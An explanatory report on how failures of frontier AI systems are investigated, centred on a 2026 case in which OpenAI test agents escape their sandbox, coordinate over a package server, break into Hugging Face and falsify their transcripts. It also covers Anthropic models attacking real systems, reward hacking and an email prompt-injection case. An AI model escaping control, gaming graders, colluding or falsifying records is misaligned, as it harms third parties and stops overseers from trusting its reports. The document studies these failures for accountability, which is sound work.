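# Independence and plurality in investigating failures of frontier AI systems

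## What independence and plurality mean in an investigation

An incident investigation is an inquiry after a failure: it establishes what happened, why, and what would prevent a repeat. Such inquiries are routine after air crashes. They are new for frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the products and agents built on them. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting through tools, such as a web browser or a command line.)

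In the AI cases, the developer (the company that trains a model and controls access to it) usually holds the model and the records of its behaviour, and employs most of the people who understand either. An outsider investigating a failure therefore has to get nearly everything they need from the party under investigation.

Independence is an investigator's ability to choose questions, obtain evidence, reach findings and publish them without the consent of the party under investigation. Plurality is the existence of more than one investigation, or more than one stated conclusion, about the same failure. Either can exist without the other. Three inquiries that all work from a file the developer compiled are plural but not very independent, while a single public body with strong powers may be independent but have nobody to check its work.

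### Evaluations, audits, prosecutions and lawsuits

A pre-release evaluation is meant to find out what a model can do before it reaches customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that two government bodies that test advanced AI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Evaluators often have to work quickly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI and the safety lab Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unlike an evaluator, who designs the test conditions, an investigator has to reconstruct conditions that nobody designed and that may never recur exactly.

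A routine audit starts from a standard. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models and assesses their risks, does something similar. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whole companies, and METR intends to repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not anyone releases a model. Audits and incident investigations overlap somewhat, since Brundage and colleagues also want serious incidents to trigger extra reviews. But an auditor can finish by reporting that a company met the standard, while an investigator who finds that everyone complied still has to explain why the failure happened.

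Criminal inquiries and lawsuits seek to establish who is responsible for harm. Aviation keeps them separate from safety investigations. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, the sole objective of a safety investigation is prevention, as Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains. The *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, adds that any proceedings to apportion blame must be separate. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, follows the same principle. Its investigations are "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties" and do not determine liability or blame, according to the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*. Under the rules of the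 NTSB (2011), its staff could not testify in court in civil suits over an accident and could give only one deposition per investigation.

The usual reasoning is that people talk more freely when their answers won't be used against them. *Beyond Training* (2026) relays a proposal to apply this to AI by separating incident reporting under the EU's AI Act from liability and setting up independent investigation authorities. Work on AI forensics, the examination of AI systems after an incident, currently tends not to make this separation. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) requires findings that can survive a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute, and includes the question of who is responsible. This raises the standard of proof but also gives a developer's lawyers a reason to hand over less.

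### Six questions about independence

Calling an investigator "independent" usually answers only one of at least six questions: who sets the scope, who selects the evidence, who supplies the expertise, who pays, who decides what is published, and where the investigators work next.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) shows why it helps to separate authority over a test's design from authority over the computing power, data, funding and model access the test runs on. In a 2025 joint exercise, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but no document records that it ran the models. Singapore and the UK led the exercise and its main testing. Across twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. The sample is small,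 the researchers coded it themselves, and it covers evaluations rather than incident investigations. Still, the pattern carries over easily to investigating an incident, where the developer's records take the place of computing power.

Scope comes first because it limits which causes an inquiry can find. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope lets a company keep its commitments in form only, and they want auditors to be free to widen an inquiry as issues emerge. Investigators do not always have this freedom. When METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examined the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI set the dates they could look at, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

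An investigator who chooses which evidence to sample is more independent than one who is handed a sample. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that both sides agree on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer cannot narrow them once the findings become uncomfortable. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should also draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason. Both measures depend on a contract. A legal power to compel evidence is stronger, but few AI investigators have one.

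Expertise in frontier AI systems is scarce outside the companies that build them. The NTSB handles a similar shortage through its party system, admitting manufacturers and operators to crash investigations as sources of technical knowledge. People investigating AI failures mostly interview company staff, as METR did with nine OpenAI researchers. Insiders save outside investigators weeks of confusion, but they may also pass on the assumptions that led to the failure.

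Payment should not depend on the result, but Brundage and colleagues think this rule is too weak on its own, because an auditor can still suspect that the next contract or continued access depends on a favorable report. Other industries treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies about 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. With so few frontier developers, an AI auditor could struggle to stay below that threshold. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats separating the payer from the evaluator as a different problem from access. Support in kind is a further complication. METR took no fee from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models for the analysis.

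Redaction, the removal of material from a report before release, can make an investigation depend on the developer's consent again just before publication. Some redaction is hard to object to, since a report may contain trade secrets or instructions for an attack. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a shortened or redacted version and give the full text to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. They also distinguish letting a company correct factual errors from letting it influence conclusions, though this distinction is harder to apply during late edits than to state.

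Future employment matters because of the revolving door, the movement of staff between investigators or regulators and the firms they examine. The standard safeguard is a cooling-off period, during which a person may not move between the two. Because few people understand frontier models, Brundage and colleagues allow exceptions, such as using a recent employee of the firm as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task instead of as lead auditor.

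### The evidence an AI inquiry needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the system, for example flawed training data. Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as a web page that carries malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are observable faults in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking an input, and the term does not imply that the agent has a mind. A single failure often has causes in all three groups, and different records are relevant to each.

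The basic record is the transcript, which contains the actions, tool outputs and reasoning from one run of an agent. An investigator can use it to establish what instruction the agent received, what it did next and what results came back. Ezell and colleagues want developers to log every component of the system, not just the model, because a filter or connecting code may have failed.

The transcript includes the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers. This reasoning can provide evidence about all three groups of causes. OpenAI's models, for instance, wrote out plans to cheat on coding tests before they cheated. But the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, and training can make the mismatch worse. When developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it could learn to hide the behaviour. A written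 plan is therefore good evidence that the model had a plan, but the lack of one is poor evidence that it did not.

An investigator with access to the model itself can re-run the incident, change one input and see whether the behaviour disappears. Re-running it requires the same model version and settings, and even then the output may differ, because these systems usually generate text partly at random.

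Training records and change logs help explain why the model was disposed to act as it did. In April 2025, an OpenAI update caused its GPT-4o model to flatter users. OpenAI hypothesized that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, caused the flattery in combination. Transcripts of the conversations could not have shown this. Staff interviews provide information that nobody wrote down, above all whether people made decisions the way the company's policy describes.

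Ezell and colleagues give a real example of an inquiry without these materials. EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed hidden instructions in an email to make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public advisories show that the system's filters did not stop the attack, but not whether the model mistook the hidden command for a user's request or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. Those are different faults and probably need different repairs.

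Time also matters because companies may delete the records an investigator needs. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements under which the company normally keeps nothing.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank investigators by how much access they have to a system. With black-box access, an investigator sees only inputs, outputs and other outward behaviour. Grey-box access adds the logs, prompts and traces of the agent's tool use recorded during deployment. White-box access adds the training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

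They illustrate this with an invented incident. A financial advice firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product, then makes a transaction nobody authorised. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the document store the assistant consults, malicious instructions in its input, a model update, or weak controls on the transaction tool. Three parties investigate.

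| Investigator | Access | What the investigator can establish | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | White-box | Poisoned examples in the later training data are linked to the steering | High |
| The advice firm | Grey-box | The corrupted document entry alone does not reproduce the behaviour; the recorded policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| A regulator | Black-box | The harmful behaviour is systematic; its source could be the model or its inputs | Low |

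The regulator also cannot show that the system it is probing is the one that caused the harm, because the developer has updated the model by the time the investigation starts. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties each observed behaviour to an exact model version, which they list among the tools the field still lacks.

The confidence column measures what the evidence can support, not how far to trust the person reporting it. In this case the developer has the best evidence, but it also has the most to lose, which is a reason to trust its report less. If it had blamed the firm's document store instead, the firm's own replay would have counted against that explanation, but neither the firm nor the regulator could have found the poisoned data. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for whoever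 was first affected to obtain.

Deeper access also rules out more kinds of deception. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few weeks of mostly black-box work can reveal glaring gaps in a company's safety practice but cannot detect deliberate concealment. Months of work with internal logs, decision records and interviews can expose cherry-picked test results, but not a long-running cover-up or an undisclosed training run.

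These levels are rough. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call them idealised, have not tried their procedure on a body of real investigations, and treat white-box techniques as indicators of a cause, not proof. Real access also tends to be incomplete. METR, for example, could read the OpenAI agents' raw chains of thought but could not query the main model involved. Charnock and colleagues, who write about pre-release testing, use "grey-box" differently, to mean a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Below, "grey-box" has its forensic meaning of access to deployment records without the weights.

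### Four forms of plurality

Parallel inquiries are separate investigations of the same event by different bodies, like the three in the invented incident. How much each adds depends on what it shares with the others. Two teams that analyse the same developer-supplied transcripts can catch each other's analytical mistakes, but both will miss any transcript the developer left out. To address this problem, Brundage and colleagues' highest level of assurance calls for several teams "with no shared dependencies", which they consider out of reach for now.

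In successive inquiries, the later body can start from the earlier report, and it may have stronger powers, new witnesses or less pressure to finish. In an AI case, the logs may have expired and the model may have changed by then, so delay harms a second inquiry more than it would if investigators could return to preserved wreckage.

Dissent within one inquiry is a published disagreement by some of its members. The members have all seen the same evidence and disagree about what follows from it, so dissent is a useful check on the inquiry's reasoning but does little to reveal facts the inquiry missed.

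Outside review means that people who did not conduct the inquiry examine its report. If the reviewing body has a formal right to comment and uses it to disagree, its comment also counts as dissent. Aviation gives some outsiders access that can help with such a review. Under Annex 13, as Uniting Aviation describes it, a state may appoint an expert if it has a special interest in a crash, for example because many of its citizens were aboard. The expert can visit the scene, see the factual information that the investigating state releases and receive the final report. A reviewer who has only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it presents, but is unlikely to notice if the investigators never received some of the evidence.

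## The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three investigations followed. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from its side. OpenAI investigated its own agents and infrastructure, with help from the security firm CrowdStrike. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research studied how the agents had behaved and reasoned.

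### The incident

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent software with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not intend to release. METR calls the research model HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI had turned off its usual filters on dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

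Many of the tasks seem to have had no legitimate solution. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever answered correctly, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among those 198. METR cites a higher estimate from the benchmark's creators, who say the intended vulnerability cannot work on 30% to 40% of the targets.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all installed software through the same internal server, which ran a package manager called Artifactory. On 8 July, agents began leaving messages for each other in the names of folders on that server. By METR's count, roughly 1,200 agents used this message board over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. METR found that the agents had a way to generate the correct flag for any task within about four hours. But in their written reasoning, they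 assumed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not obtained its flag in the intended way. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool this check, although OpenAI did not run one.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose internal files, and by the afternoon agents were running their own commands on those servers. About 700 agents joined in. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

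OpenAI had not noticed its agents' attack when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's own research systems, and on 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials when OpenAI asked it to. Hugging Face had also found an outside storage account that the agents had used and the name of OpenAI's package server. The two companies compared their findings and realized they had been separately investigating the same attack.

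### Three accounts of one attack

| Account | Main evidence | Period | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own systems, and logs from a code sandbox the attackers used | 9 to 13 July | A detailed technical record of the intrusion |
| OpenAI | Its infrastructure, test and training records | April to late July | Precursors, missed warnings, the attack on its own systems, fixes |
| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, interviews with OpenAI researchers | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July | How many agents took part, how they cooperated and why they attacked |

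In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system" and reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company then published a technical timeline in late July. The passages reproduced in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* say that investigators recovered about 17,600 attacker actions and sorted them into some 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the actions down by day, with 7,677 on 11 July.

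Hugging Face could see in detail what the attackers did, but it had little information about who they were. Its timeline still describes "an autonomous AI agent" driven by a combination of OpenAI models, while METR later counted about 700 agents. If this is a mistake, it is understandable, because agents that share credentials, tools and a staging server probably look like a single intruder to the victim, and OpenAI held the records that distinguish them.

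OpenAI's report covers the longest period and is the only one of the three that discusses OpenAI's own conduct at length. Agents left their first message on the package server on 12 May, during training. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the server out, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or what it meant.

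OpenAI was also the only investigator with access to the training runs. It found that training had rewarded models for some kinds of cheating, and that models probed the surrounding infrastructure more often over the course of a run that contributed to HPIM. Agents also learned during training to improvise communication channels. These findings do the most to explain why the agents were disposed to behave as they did, but no outsider has published a check of them.

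CrowdStrike might have provided a fourth account. OpenAI writes that it engaged outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, "to validate key findings" and to suggest improvements. Elsewhere it describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts it retained to assist its lawyers. OpenAI does not specify in the report which findings CrowdStrike validated, how, or whether CrowdStrike disagreed with any. Readers therefore can't treat CrowdStrike's involvement as a separate account, although it may well have made the report more accurate.

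Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report also leaves out the agents' prompt and contains no code. It doesn't include the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference three weeks earlier, either. METR partly fills these gaps by printing many of the agents' messages from July and describing the instructions, which told agents to use only the intended vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail.

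The most important disagreement between OpenAI and METR is over motive. OpenAI presents the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. METR found that the agents had little need for solutions by then, because they could already generate the flags. The most common reason in their chains of thought was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it, although some agents did hope to find solutions to specific tasks. METR's account is better supported because it explains why the agents went ahead with the attack after they had the answers. The motive also affects what would prevent a repeat. Hiding the answers more carefully would help prevent theft, but it would do little to stop agents from attacking a third party to defeat a check on their honesty.

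The two reports also define the scope of the incident differently. While some agents were breaking into Hugging Face, others were trying to make OpenAI's package server distribute doctored, easier versions of the test software. OpenAI classes this as separate activity that did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack. In METR's account, both efforts grew out of the same campaign to fool the scorer, and an agent that coordinated much of the campaign sent others into Hugging Face's network partly to look for a way to swap the test software.

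Smaller discrepancies between the accounts show what evidence each investigator was using. OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 valid Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July, while METR reports that the agent found two. OpenAI dates the first entry on the rebuilt server's message board to 16:01 UTC on 8 July. METR, which had access to the agent's reasoning, dates the first message intended for other agents to about 23:00, seven hours after the agent discovered that it could create folders there. The 16:01 entry was probably one of that agent's experiments, which would look the same as a message in a server log.

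METR had no chance to resolve any of this before publication. OpenAI saw several drafts of METR's report and drew on the investigation for its own, but METR did not see OpenAI's report until both came out on 26 August.

### The terms of the METR and Redwood inquiry

Three people carried out the inquiry: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, although only the first was originally planned.

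On 29 July they agreed seven questions with OpenAI:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, in order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the design of ExploitGym contribute?

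The first six resemble questions that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind shortly before. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement excluded a good deal more:

- whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern of similar incidents
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it
- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective
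- how far the security compromise went, including whether the agents used the board to attack anyone else
- how well OpenAI investigated, and whether its planned fixes would work
- the earlier incidents in training, and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure
- whether the claims in OpenAI's report and its Black Hat talk were true

The first three exclusions cover topics from METR's own proposal. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had wanted such investigations to establish what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. METR was able to study the motives but not their origins. Most of the other exclusions concern OpenAI's performance, so even an inquiry that answered all seven questions perfectly could not have found that OpenAI had been careless.

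OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that a model first gained administrator access to the package server on 26 June, but METR had no mandate to confirm this. The investigators saw almost nothing from before 7 July. They received one earlier transcript, at their request, and OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing from the days in between. Yet OpenAI's own report describes agents running commands on the server and sharing credentials during those days. It is also unclear what happened to the earlier messages. METR relays OpenAI's statement that the rebuild on 6 July erased them, while OpenAI writes that it preserved the old server's storage. Both can be true if OpenAI wiped the live system and kept a copy, in which case the messages may still exist, although METR did not see them.

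METR took no fee, but it accepted free model use that it values at about $400,000. Over the three visits, OpenAI also raised the speed limit on that use from 40 million to 400 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per minute. The investigators could not query HPIM, the model behind roughly 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not re-run the incident to test a cause. They also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to ask for each dataset.

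OpenAI agreed from the outset that METR could publish the broad scope and terms of the engagement, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction. METR certifies at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This certification is useful because it puts METR's reputation behind that claim.

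The redactions still left readers of the public report with less evidence. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased others. METR omitted one passage, about whether an agent expected its method of falsifying records to work on the scorer, because it was too unsure of the meaning to paraphrase it. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained and used HPIM.

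OpenAI commented on drafts in four rounds between 2 and 24 August. METR made corrections in response, and also edited for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Brundage and colleagues would allow factual corrections but not influence on conclusions. Changes in emphasis fall somewhere between the two, and outsiders cannot tell how large they were without seeing the drafts.

### How the findings changed with access

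| Visit | Transcripts | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Main types of message identified; sophistication of the coordination still unclear |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Nearly complete record of agents on the board; large projects reconstructed; falsified records found |

For the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts it had selected, along with a partial reconstruction of the message board. The investigators asked for more and got about 200 further transcripts. Late on the last day, they also received the full contents of the board, about 1.2 million entries, most of them file fragments. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

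OpenAI had found these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the vulnerabilities that the agents used. This is a sensible way to find an attack quickly, but it is more likely to find agents at the moment of breaking in than agents that had spent days on other schemes to fool the scorer. The resulting sample could easily make the attack look more self-contained than it was, even if nobody at OpenAI intended it to.

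On 3 August, METR sent OpenAI a proposal for wider datasets, but offered to go ahead without them if the report could state clearly what might be missing. OpenAI accepted that offer because assembling the data would have taken substantial extra time. During the second visit, the investigators therefore used the same roughly 285 transcripts and tested how much the transcripts left out.

The test compared two separate records of the same activity, the message board and the agents' transcripts. If the transcripts were complete, each message should have matched an action in one of them. The investigators drew 100 messages at random, leaving out file fragments, and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six.

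Fifteen messages are too few for a reliable estimate, since three out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 messages. It picked out about 300 that were clearly about attacking Hugging Face and traced 25% of them to agents in the set, with a margin of error of around five percentage points. After allowing for authors that the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that METR's dataset contained roughly 30% of the relevant agent activity. METR had based its second draft, submitted on 7 August, on this dataset.

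OpenAI reported this figure to METR on 12 August and invited the investigators back. This time it selected transcripts using a simple search, similar to a method METR had proposed, for any ExploitGym agent that had interacted with the main message board between 7 and 13 July. The search produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had, bringing the total to about 1,300.

METR repeated the test with a fresh sample of 100 messages. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and evidence that agents in the dataset were responsible for another six, but could not identify the author of the last one. METR concludes that the agents in the dataset accounted for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. That is slightly more than the sample alone can support, since one unattributed message in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95%. Many of the transcripts also had gaps,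 so METR estimates that it held a little over 90% of what the agents had done on the board. METR also estimated the gaps by another method, but OpenAI redacted part of the reasoning, so readers cannot fully check that estimate.

The test can't detect agents that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, and it depends on the copy of the board being complete. OpenAI made that copy on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the system that hosted the board. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed, and considers it unlikely that they altered the record much.

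METR made several of its main findings only on the third visit, when it was able to reconstruct the agents' large joint projects in order and sort the messages on the board by purpose. It also learned that PHASEONE, which appears throughout the messages, was part of the name of the agent that had handed out work to hundreds of others. METR had previously misread it as the name of a stage in one of the projects. On the same visit, METR learned that agents had succeeded in falsifying some of their own records.

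If METR had published after its second visit, as it had offered to, its report would have lacked all of this. The report would have warned readers that important events might be missing, without identifying them. METR had no legal power to demand the missing material. Its willingness to print the limitation seems to have helped persuade OpenAI to share more, since OpenAI said it made the last invitation to provide a more complete set of transcripts. But OpenAI could also have chosen to share nothing further and let METR publish the report with that limitation.

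### Falsified records

An inquiry into an AI agent's actions depends on its transcript. In this case, some agents found ways to make transcripts show a command or result that differed from what had actually happened. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its dataset.

All the cases of transcript manipulation METR noticed were small, obvious trials. Where agents wrote down a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, not a human reader. But the same transcripts were METR's main evidence, and a falsification good enough to deceive a scorer might also deceive an investigator. The search that found the 96 cases missed some that METR knew about from elsewhere. METR thinks extensive undetected tampering is unlikely, because it would expect to have seen some attempts between the crude trials and perfect concealment. That argument is reasonable but not strong,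 given how quickly the agents were improving their methods. METR found no case of an agent altering earlier entries, at least up to 13 July.

Here the two reports published on 26 August appear to contradict each other. OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their outputs and logs, but writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found falsified results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Perhaps OpenAI's monitors read a different log, or perhaps OpenAI meant only that no agent had rewritten its past entries. Without an explanation from OpenAI, METR's finding carries more weight because it describes a specific case in which an agent ran a command that should have printed one word and then paused, but the transcript shows a different word and no pause.

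Records that the agents could not reach would help settle such doubts. Hugging Face has some evidence of this kind, drawn from its own systems. METR used it a little. It confirmed from the transcripts that agents lost access on the day Hugging Face reported cutting them off, and it relied on both companies' timelines for technical details of the intrusion. Systematically comparing the 17,600 actions with the 1,300 transcripts would be a much stronger test, but none of the three investigations describes doing so.

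### AI models as analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for the three investigators to read in six days. They gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed other agents. The agents searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, sorted messages and wrote up what they found, and the investigators then checked selected passages by hand. The agents' analysis ran to well over a thousand pages. METR ran twelve searches across the full dataset. For three of them, including one for agents evading security monitoring, it did not have time to read or use much of the resulting analysis.

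METR reports errors that a careful human would probably not have made. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that further errors remain, and is less confident in its account of this incident than in its accounts of simpler incidents, where people can read the evidence themselves.

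Bias is harder to correct than error. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, and that agent suggested the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

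GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, as the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. METR acknowledges that its method would not have been reliable if the analysis agents had been deceptive, and that reading about agents colluding might have made them more likely to collude. It noticed no lying but is not confident that it would have. This matters most for the negative findings. For example, METR reports that agents only rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, but this finding rests largely on searches by a model with a known tendency to read such behaviour charitably. The positive findings are more reliable because a person could look at the passage in question.

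A model from another developer would have avoided the direct conflict of interest, but OpenAI would presumably have refused to show raw chains of thought to a competitor's system. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's premises would have avoided that disclosure, though it might have been less capable. A better option than either would have been to run two unrelated models over the same transcripts and have people read the passages where the models disagreed. This seems affordable for an inquiry that used $400,000 of computing in six days.

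### The dispute over independence

Critics replied that this should not be called an independent investigation, mainly because it depended on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the evidence and could redact anything not yet public. It could also end the arrangement at any time, or decline to invite METR back after the next incident. The critics argued that OpenAI gained a reputation for accepting outside scrutiny without having to accept much. Most of them praised the investigators' work and criticized OpenAI instead, and some wanted legislation to make such access compulsory.

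METR concedes part of this in a footnote, writing that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and that the investigators knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims. The admission is unusually candid, but it leaves out which judgement calls were affected and in which direction.

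The inquiry does well on one of the four parts of independence. The investigators did not choose their questions freely, could not obtain evidence without OpenAI's agreement, and could not publish non-public material over its objection. But there is decent evidence that METR's findings were its own. Its report contradicts OpenAI's on motive and on whether tampering reached the transcripts, and OpenAI let both findings through. If OpenAI had been using its redaction rights mainly to protect its own version of events, it would have had good reason to remove them. However, the questions kept METR away from the subjects most likely to embarrass OpenAI.

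Some critics went further and argued that METR should have publicly withdrawn once it was clear that it would not see how the agents' cooperation had begun. Withdrawing could have put pressure on OpenAI, which stood to benefit from being able to cite an outside review. But it would also have left the public with only OpenAI's account of the agents' motives, and the falsified transcripts might never have been discovered. METR's decision to stay looks right given what it found, although METR could not have known on 29 July that OpenAI would invite it back twice.

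METR considers the exercise "an excellent precedent" for investigations by third parties. That view is defensible, because OpenAI let outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way, handed over more than a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, and widened access when the first datasets proved inadequate. Critics worry that other developers will copy the terms without being as open. A company could offer the same seven questions, the same redaction rights and a single two-day visit with 80 transcripts of its own choosing, and say it was following the precedent.

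## METR's work inside Anthropic, September to December 2026

METR also worked inside Anthropic in these months, for much longer than the six days it spent at OpenAI. Anthropic had disclosed agent incidents of its own, and in September METR agreed to investigate them. METR's publications about Anthropic since then have all covered other subjects, but they are a good test of what an outside assessor can find and publish on terms the developer sets.

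### The incidents Anthropic disclosed

On 30 July 2026, two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. The models included Claude Mythos 5, one of its most powerful, and an internal research model. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

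According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access. They also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the research model broke into systems that belonged to outsiders. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 targeted the website of a real company.

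Anthropic found these incidents by searching its own records. Axios reports that it had gone through more than 141,000 cybersecurity test records by the time of the July announcement. It later scanned 481 million transcripts. Its assessment of 9 September covers four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic then notified the affected parties. The public first learned of the incidents from Anthropic and still knows them mainly through its account, whereas in the OpenAI case the victim noticed and disclosed the attack first.

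Anthropic's most useful evidence comes from testing whether the models acted as they did because they believed what they had been told about the simulation. Anthropic edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then re-ran it. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm. METR could not do this kind of re-run at OpenAI. One reason to believe the result is that it reflects badly on Anthropic's own model. Anthropic released the transcript so that others could build on the analysis.

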